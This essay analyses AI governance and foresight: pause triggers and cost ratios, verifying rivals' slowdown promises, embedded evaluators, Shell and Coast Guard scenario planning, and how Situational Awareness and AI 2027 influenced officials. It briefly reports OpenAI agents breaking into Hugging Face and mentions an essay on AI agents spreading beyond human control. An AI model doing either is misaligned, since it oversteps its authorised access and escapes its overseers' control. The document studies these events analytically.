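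It is easy to satisfy a duty to reassess by holding a meeting and changing nothing. OpenAI's monitoring rules suggest a stricter approach that still leaves room for judgement. When the monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. The company later built a control that can stop a research run's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to IT之家.

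Such a rule is easy to accept when a false alarm interrupts one experiment for an afternoon. Restricting a whole industry costs much more. Suppose that wrongly allowing a dangerous model does nine times as much harm as wrongly restricting a safe one. If p is the chance that the model is dangerous, restriction is better when

9p > 1 − p,

which means p > 10%. At a ratio of two to one, the chance would have to exceed a third. Sarma and colleagues warn that people underestimate the cost of restriction, because nobody can count the inventions that a premature rule prevented.

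People will argue about the ratio, but they can do so before a specific model exists and a company has money at stake. A law could then require an outside evaluator to report whether it can rule out a named capability. If the evaluator can't, a restriction would take effect after 30 days unless a minister published reasons for blocking it. This keeps the judgement that Sarma and colleagues want, but the minister would have to justify not acting.

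### Promises that rivals can believe

A promise to slow down helps little if rivals don't believe it. Rivals need to measure the trigger in the same way, be able to check that the other side is complying, and know that if they hold back, others will too.

How quickly they can check matters more as the contest nears its end. Take the version of the testing game in which testing together pays each developer 4, skipping tests alone pays 5, and skipping together pays 2. Now let them play every month, until one month turns out to be the last. A developer that secretly skips gains 1 each month until its rival finds out. From then on both skip, and it loses 2 each month compared with honesty. If δ is the chance that the contest continues from one month to the next, and the cheating stays hidden for k months, honesty pays at least as well when

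2δᵏ ≥ 1 − δᵏ, or δᵏ ≥ 1/3.

If the contest has a 10% chance of ending each month, the promise holds for up to ten months of concealment (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). At 30%, it holds for only three (0.7³ ≈ 0.34). Annual inspections would be too infrequent in both cases.

The same difficulty is greater among states. *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* suggests that governments agree now to act if dangerous capabilities appear, and says signatories would verify one another's compliance because it is in their interest. One reader replied "How, exactly?" and asked whether the plan was to race to the brink and hope to stop there. Wanting to verify compliance doesn't give governments the means to do it, and if a treaty delays inspections until dangerous capabilities are close, inspections would begin when cheating is most tempting.

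The proposals of September 2026 at least begin with inspection. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination among developers on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. By 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* had named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the organisations that would do this work. The terms of their work cover a secure workspace at the company, discussions with employees, conflicts of interest and publication.

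This is a modest success for reciprocity, since one company moved first and another followed within about two months. It is also promising for verification. Anthropic also plans to keep central records of all its critical development work, and an assessor with access to them could confirm that a training run had stopped. Rivals would still have to trust what the assessor was allowed to publish, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence behind METR's last assessment.

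Shared measurement is the weakest part. Anthropic's trigger is a doubling in the pace of progress and OpenAI's best-tested trigger is a level of hacking ability, so when one company reaches its trigger, the other can't use that to decide when to act. METR now has a role at both companies, and could apply one measure of research acceleration to each and report the results in the same form. The companies would also need to say what they would do at a given level of acceleration, and neither has done so.

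Other developers would also have to join. Mark Zuckerberg suggested in September that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, even though Meta had just delayed a model over safety and security concerns. Under Anthropic's current policy, a single such competitor with a highly capable model and no strong case for its safety would release Anthropic from its promise to match the others.

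## Whether organisations that use foresight act on it

An if-then commitment names an action, so outsiders can check later whether the developer took it. Scenario exercises rarely produce such commitments. To show that an exercise mattered, someone has to trace a decision back to it, usually years later. This usually requires help from the people who ran the exercise, who tend to remember it as important.

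### Shell before the oil shock

The most famous case is Shell in the early 1970s. Oil companies then assumed that the Middle East would keep pumping as much oil as their customers wanted. Pierre Wack, a planner at Shell, reasoned that countries with few people and a lot of oil, such as Saudi Arabia, would soon earn more than they could usefully spend, so oil left in the ground might be a better investment than money in the bank. He expected them to hold back production and force up the price within a few years. Shell's managers also saw a scenario in which supply kept up with demand, but Wack's team called it the "three-miracle" scenario because it needed three very unlikely things to happen together.

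In October 1973 Arab producers cut their oil output during a war with Israel, and by January the price of oil had roughly quadrupled. Admirers of Shell's scenario planning say it made the company quicker than its rivals to cut back on new refineries and tankers.

Wack was more modest in his 1985 *Harvard Business Review* account, conceding that many managers had found the scenarios interesting and then carried on much as before. That fits Schoemaker and Phadnis's judgement that the less farsighted scenarios Shell wrote after the shock had more effect on the company. Managers may be more willing to listen just after a shock.

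Shell was already the second largest of the big oil companies before the crisis, although popular versions of the story say that foresight lifted it from the weakest of them to nearly the strongest. It also sold more oil than it produced, so it had reason to worry about supply even without scenarios. The case is therefore good evidence that planners can foresee a danger, but much weaker evidence that their foresight made Shell prosper.

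### The Coast Guard's Evergreen exercises

The US Coast Guard is a more useful case because both critics and admirers have examined it. It began scenario exercises in 1998 under the name Long View and renamed them Evergreen in 2003. Roughly every four years, officers and civilians imagine what the service would need to be in several futures, then look for strategies that would work across them. In its 2013 description of the process, the Coast Guard counted more than 600 contributors. According to an earlier Coast Guard document, Evergreen is meant to identify robust strategies and to create a shared understanding of where the service should be heading and why. Many senior leaders came to regard the shared understanding as more important.

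Scoblic studied Evergreen qualitatively for his dissertation and concluded that it had helped the Coast Guard both to develop strategy for the distant future and to act in the present. He called this "scrappy foresight", meaning that imagination is a valuable but inexpensive resource. In Mechanical Dolphin's *The Only Winning Move* (2020), an interview, he says that participants also began to think differently about time, without noticing that they had picked this up from the exercise. When the interviewer compares scenario planning to therapy, Scoblic accepts that one could see the exercises as therapeutic for the Coast Guard, because they turned its attention to the longer term.

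RAND reached a much less flattering conclusion the same year. Its *Developing New Future Scenarios for the U.S. Coast Guard's Evergreen Strategic Foresight* found that the service's planning "generally lack[s] obvious connections" to any systematic foresight, a finding quoted in *The Coast Guard* (2022), which the retired Coast Guard commander James Valentine wrote for the Center for a New American Security. RAND looked at the documents that feed into the budget and found that none had "a robust connection with the work that Evergreen does". RAND wasn't hostile to the method, and its report proposes a way to write better scenarios for the same programme.

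Valentine also scored eight Coast Guard strategy documents for 15 signs of strategic thinking, such as linking the past to the future or explaining what causes a problem. None scored above 3. A single Marine Corps planning document scored 15, the same as the eight Coast Guard documents combined. He found that 65% of the tasks in the Coast Guard documents concerned using existing people and equipment, compared with 5% in the Marine Corps document.

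These scores look more precise than they are. Valentine devised the signs and did the scoring himself, and he chose the Marine document because the Marines had recently made radical changes. That document is also a commander's guidance for a whole service, whereas most of the Coast Guard documents cover one subject, such as illegal fishing. His six interviews are a small sample, although the officers' complaints are fairly consistent. One captain described the service as trapped in "a tyranny of the now".

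### Can both accounts be true?

Scoblic studied how the exercises affected the people and the organisation, while RAND looked for a link between the exercises and the budget. An officer might take part in Evergreen as a captain, become an admiral ten years later and make a better decision because of the exercise. No planning document would record the connection, so RAND's method would miss it. But people can credit an exercise with ideas they would have had anyway, and interviews are poor at detecting this.

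The successes attributed to Evergreen suggest another explanation. Government Executive's *Federal Foresight Community of Interest Turns Five* (2019) credits foresight with leading the Coast Guard to emphasise Arctic missions more from 2005, after its exercises suggested that melting ice would open new sea routes. IBM Center for The Business of Government's *20th Anniversary* makes a similar claim about cybersecurity. The critics' evidence covers some of the same subjects.

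| Subject | What supporters credit to Evergreen | What the critics found |
|---|---|---|
| Sectors, which put local operations under a single command | The idea of merging safety work with other operations | Sectors began in 2003 and by 2022 had still not received all the people and equipment in the original plan |
| The Arctic | Earlier preparation for missions there | By 2022 the service still couldn't measure whether its 2013 Arctic strategy was working |
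| Cybersecurity | Bringing the subject to senior leaders' attention | The 2021 cyber strategy scored 2 out of 15 |

In the first two cases, the idea became policy but was carried out poorly. An officer told Valentine that he had asked several admirals whether Sectors would ever get their full resources. The admirals indicated that this wouldn't happen, because the Sectors' hard work let the service use those resources elsewhere.

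Some invented numbers show how a programme could look successful in interviews and unsuccessful in a budget review. Suppose an idea from an exercise has an even chance of getting into a strategy, then an even chance of being assigned to an office, of receiving money, and of being finished. Half the ideas would appear in strategies, where participants could point to them with some pride. Only

0.5⁴ ≈ 6%

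would ever be finished.

It is also hard to say how much Evergreen contributed even to the successful ideas. The service set up Sectors just after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when it was moving into the new Department of Homeland Security and would have had to reorganise anyway. By 2005 the melting of Arctic ice was already known without a scenario exercise.

The link between foresight and strategy may have improved since RAND's review. RAND's *Paratus Futurum* lists two games, in January and March 2022, that were meant to inform the Coast Guard commandant's strategy. Admiral Linda Fagan became commandant that June, and four more games explored the strategy between December 2022 and August 2023. This timing means the games could have influenced the strategy, but it doesn't show that they did.

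The link between the Coast Guard's foresight and its budget looks as weak as ever. *Actions Needed to Address Affordability Challenges*, a report by the US Congress's auditors, GAO, found that the Coast Guard plans to spend over $40 billion on new ships and aircraft but still makes short-term budget decisions that hide the long-term trade-offs. The Evergreen foresight programme continues, and *How the Coast Guard is planning for the 2040s and beyond* (Shapiro, 2025) describes its new reports on space, Antarctica, seabed security and hostile acts short of war. A programme that has lasted this long is probably cheap and well liked, but its survival doesn't show that the Coast Guard acts on its findings.

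### Foresight near the top of government

The Coast Guard's trouble may come partly from foresight's position within government. *Strategic Foresight in the Federal Government* reports interviews with people doing this work in 19 US agencies. According to First Branch Forecast's summary, *Foresight in the Federal Government* (2020), many interviewees wanted a central office to coordinate foresight and set priorities. They also warned that support can fade when an agency's leaders change.

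Singapore already has such an office. Its Centre for Strategic Futures is part of the Prime Minister's Office, so its staff can bring a scenario to a senior official without going through several layers of management. This removes one of the Coast Guard's obstacles. We can't tell from this whether the office has improved Singapore's decisions, because much of the evidence comes from the government's own account of its methods, and Singapore differs from the United States in too many other ways for a fair comparison. For example, one party has governed Singapore for decades, which would make long-term planning easier with or without such an office.

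### What AI companies were rehearsing in October 2026

AI developers run exercises too, though outsiders know little about them. *AI companies plot “the day after”* (Ya Libnan, 2026) reprints an Axios report from October on how companies are preparing for a catastrophe caused by AI. OpenAI was the only company to go on the record. A spokesperson said its teams "discuss and work through a range of potential scenarios" but that it doesn't treat these scenarios as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

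The more dramatic claims come from unnamed sources, who told Axios that executives were privately working through how a public revolt might unfold after a large cyberattack cut off banking, the internet, or even power and water. Many industry insiders expected a major event within six to twelve months. The planners assumed Democrats would do well in the November elections and then move fast to shut AI down, but would face divisions in their own party, an economy that depends on AI investment, and models that anyone can already download.

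Other outlets made the story look better supported than it was. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* and Digital Trends' *AI companies expect a catastrophic AI incident* both relied on Axios, so all three articles rest on the same anonymous sources. Digital Trends also changed an important detail. Axios described a hacker who used AI tools in a campaign against South Korean financial organisations, including two banks, but Digital Trends said rogue AI agents attacked the banks. The difference matters to planners because catching a criminal and shutting down an uncontrolled system require different preparations.

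If the anonymous account is right, the exercises have led mainly to political action. Companies were hurrying to educate members of Congress to influence the laws that might follow a disaster. In assumption-based planning, this is a shaping action that protects a company's freedom to operate. Helping power companies and banks withstand the attack would be a hedge against the disaster itself. The companies may be doing this too, but the report covers this much less.

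OpenAI employs people to think about the longer term. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes an essay by Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, about AI agents that earn money, buy computing power and spread beyond human control. It is less clear who at the company would make decisions based on such a scenario. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team in July and divided the work among other teams. OpenAI denies this. The dispute matters because the Coast Guard's experience suggests that ideas tend to disappear when no one is clearly responsible for them. Valentine recommended a permanent strategy office there for much the same reason.

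OpenAI could settle some of these doubts without revealing its scenarios. After each exercise, it could publish one decision it changed as a result, name the person responsible and give a date for carrying it out.

### Who read *Situational Awareness* and *AI 2027*

Two published works on the future of AI have reached a much larger audience than the few people who see companies' private exercises, including some readers with power or money.

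In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays. He argued that artificial general intelligence by 2027 was "strikingly plausible", that AI companies were failing to protect their secrets from China, and that the American government would eventually run a project to build superintelligence. He wanted the United States to have a comfortable lead, partly so that it could slow down for safety at the critical moment.

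Ivanka Trump recommended the essays on social media that September, when she held no public office. In November, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence. The recommendation resembles Aschenbrenner's project, but this is weak evidence that the essays influenced the commission, as some readers assumed. The Manhattan Project is probably the first comparison any American official would think of, and the commission's job is to study competition with China, so it had reason to recommend competing without having read the essays.

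Aschenbrenner's influence on investors is better documented. He started an investment fund with the same name as his essays, and its backers included Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe. By 2025 the fund managed more than $1.5 billion. Investing in a business built on his forecasts is a more definite response than a recommendation. Still, the sum is tiny compared with the more than $1 trillion that large technology companies have spent on AI infrastructure, according to Tom's Hardware.

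US Vice President JD Vance told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat in May 2025 that he had read *AI 2027*, referring to it as the paper by an earlier guest on Douthat's podcast (Daniel Kokotajlo). Douthat also asked whether the government could step in to stop an AI that was getting out of control. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) quotes Vance's reply, which began "I don't know". He worried that if America paused and China did not, Americans might end up "enslaved" to Chinese AI.

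In the scenario's race ending, the committee acts on the same fear, with disastrous results. The writers presumably meant the committee's reasoning to alarm readers, but Vance seems to have agreed with at least part of it. The scenario may not have persuaded him, because he already held similar views. In February 2025, two months before *AI 2027* appeared, he told a summit in Paris that the AI future would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety".

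### Feeding a race or warning against one

Saffron Huang, a researcher at Anthropic, objected to *AI 2027* soon after its publication. She argued that it made a frightening future more likely by making it look almost unavoidable and giving too little attention to the points where people could change course. Scoblic describes a related danger in *Mechanical Dolphin*. Even people who know that a scenario isn't a prediction may adopt it as their main hypothesis and begin to see evidence for it everywhere.

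Kokotajlo and his colleagues can answer that people die in their scenario because developers race. Some developers did later argue for caution. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no AI company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". But he wrote this 17 months after *AI 2027* appeared and only two months after OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face. The break-in is enough to explain his statement, and is a much simpler explanation than the scenario's influence.

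The evidence for the charge is slightly stronger for *Situational Awareness*, since Aschenbrenner openly urged the United States to stay ahead and his readers invested money based on his predictions. There is too little public evidence to tell which way *AI 2027* influenced anyone. Both works may have mostly given people better arguments for what they already believed. For example, *AI 2027* depicts the contest with China as both close and deadly, so readers who fear China more than AI can cite how close it is, and those who fear AI more can cite the danger.

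Better evidence would need to distinguish a scenario's influence from a coincidence. One approach is to look for details that an official is unlikely to have got from anywhere else. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 20% chance that a scenario influenced a particular policy. If the policy is simply to beat China, it might be 60% likely with the scenario's influence and 50% likely without it, so finding it raises her estimate only to

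(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.5) ≈ 23%.

If the policy shares an unusual feature with the scenario, such as the composition of an oversight committee, that match might be 60% likely if the scenario influenced the policy and 5% likely if it didn't. Her estimate of the probability of influence then rises to 75%. Drafts of the policy from before and after an official read the scenario would be even better evidence, as would minutes of the meeting where people discussed it. Interviews with the policy's opponents would also help, since they have less reason to flatter the scenario's writers.

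Records of this kind may take decades to become public. In the meantime, researchers could run an experiment like that of Phadnis and colleagues, who randomly assigned transport experts to different scenarios. They could give one group of officials the race ending of *AI 2027*, a second group the slowdown ending, and a third an article on another subject, then ask everyone whether they would support a conditional pause in AI training. With 100 people in each group, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than 14 percentage points between any two groups. The experiment could show whether the frightening race ending makes people more willing to pause or more afraid of coming second, but not what officials would do in office, because they would know that nothing depended on their answers.
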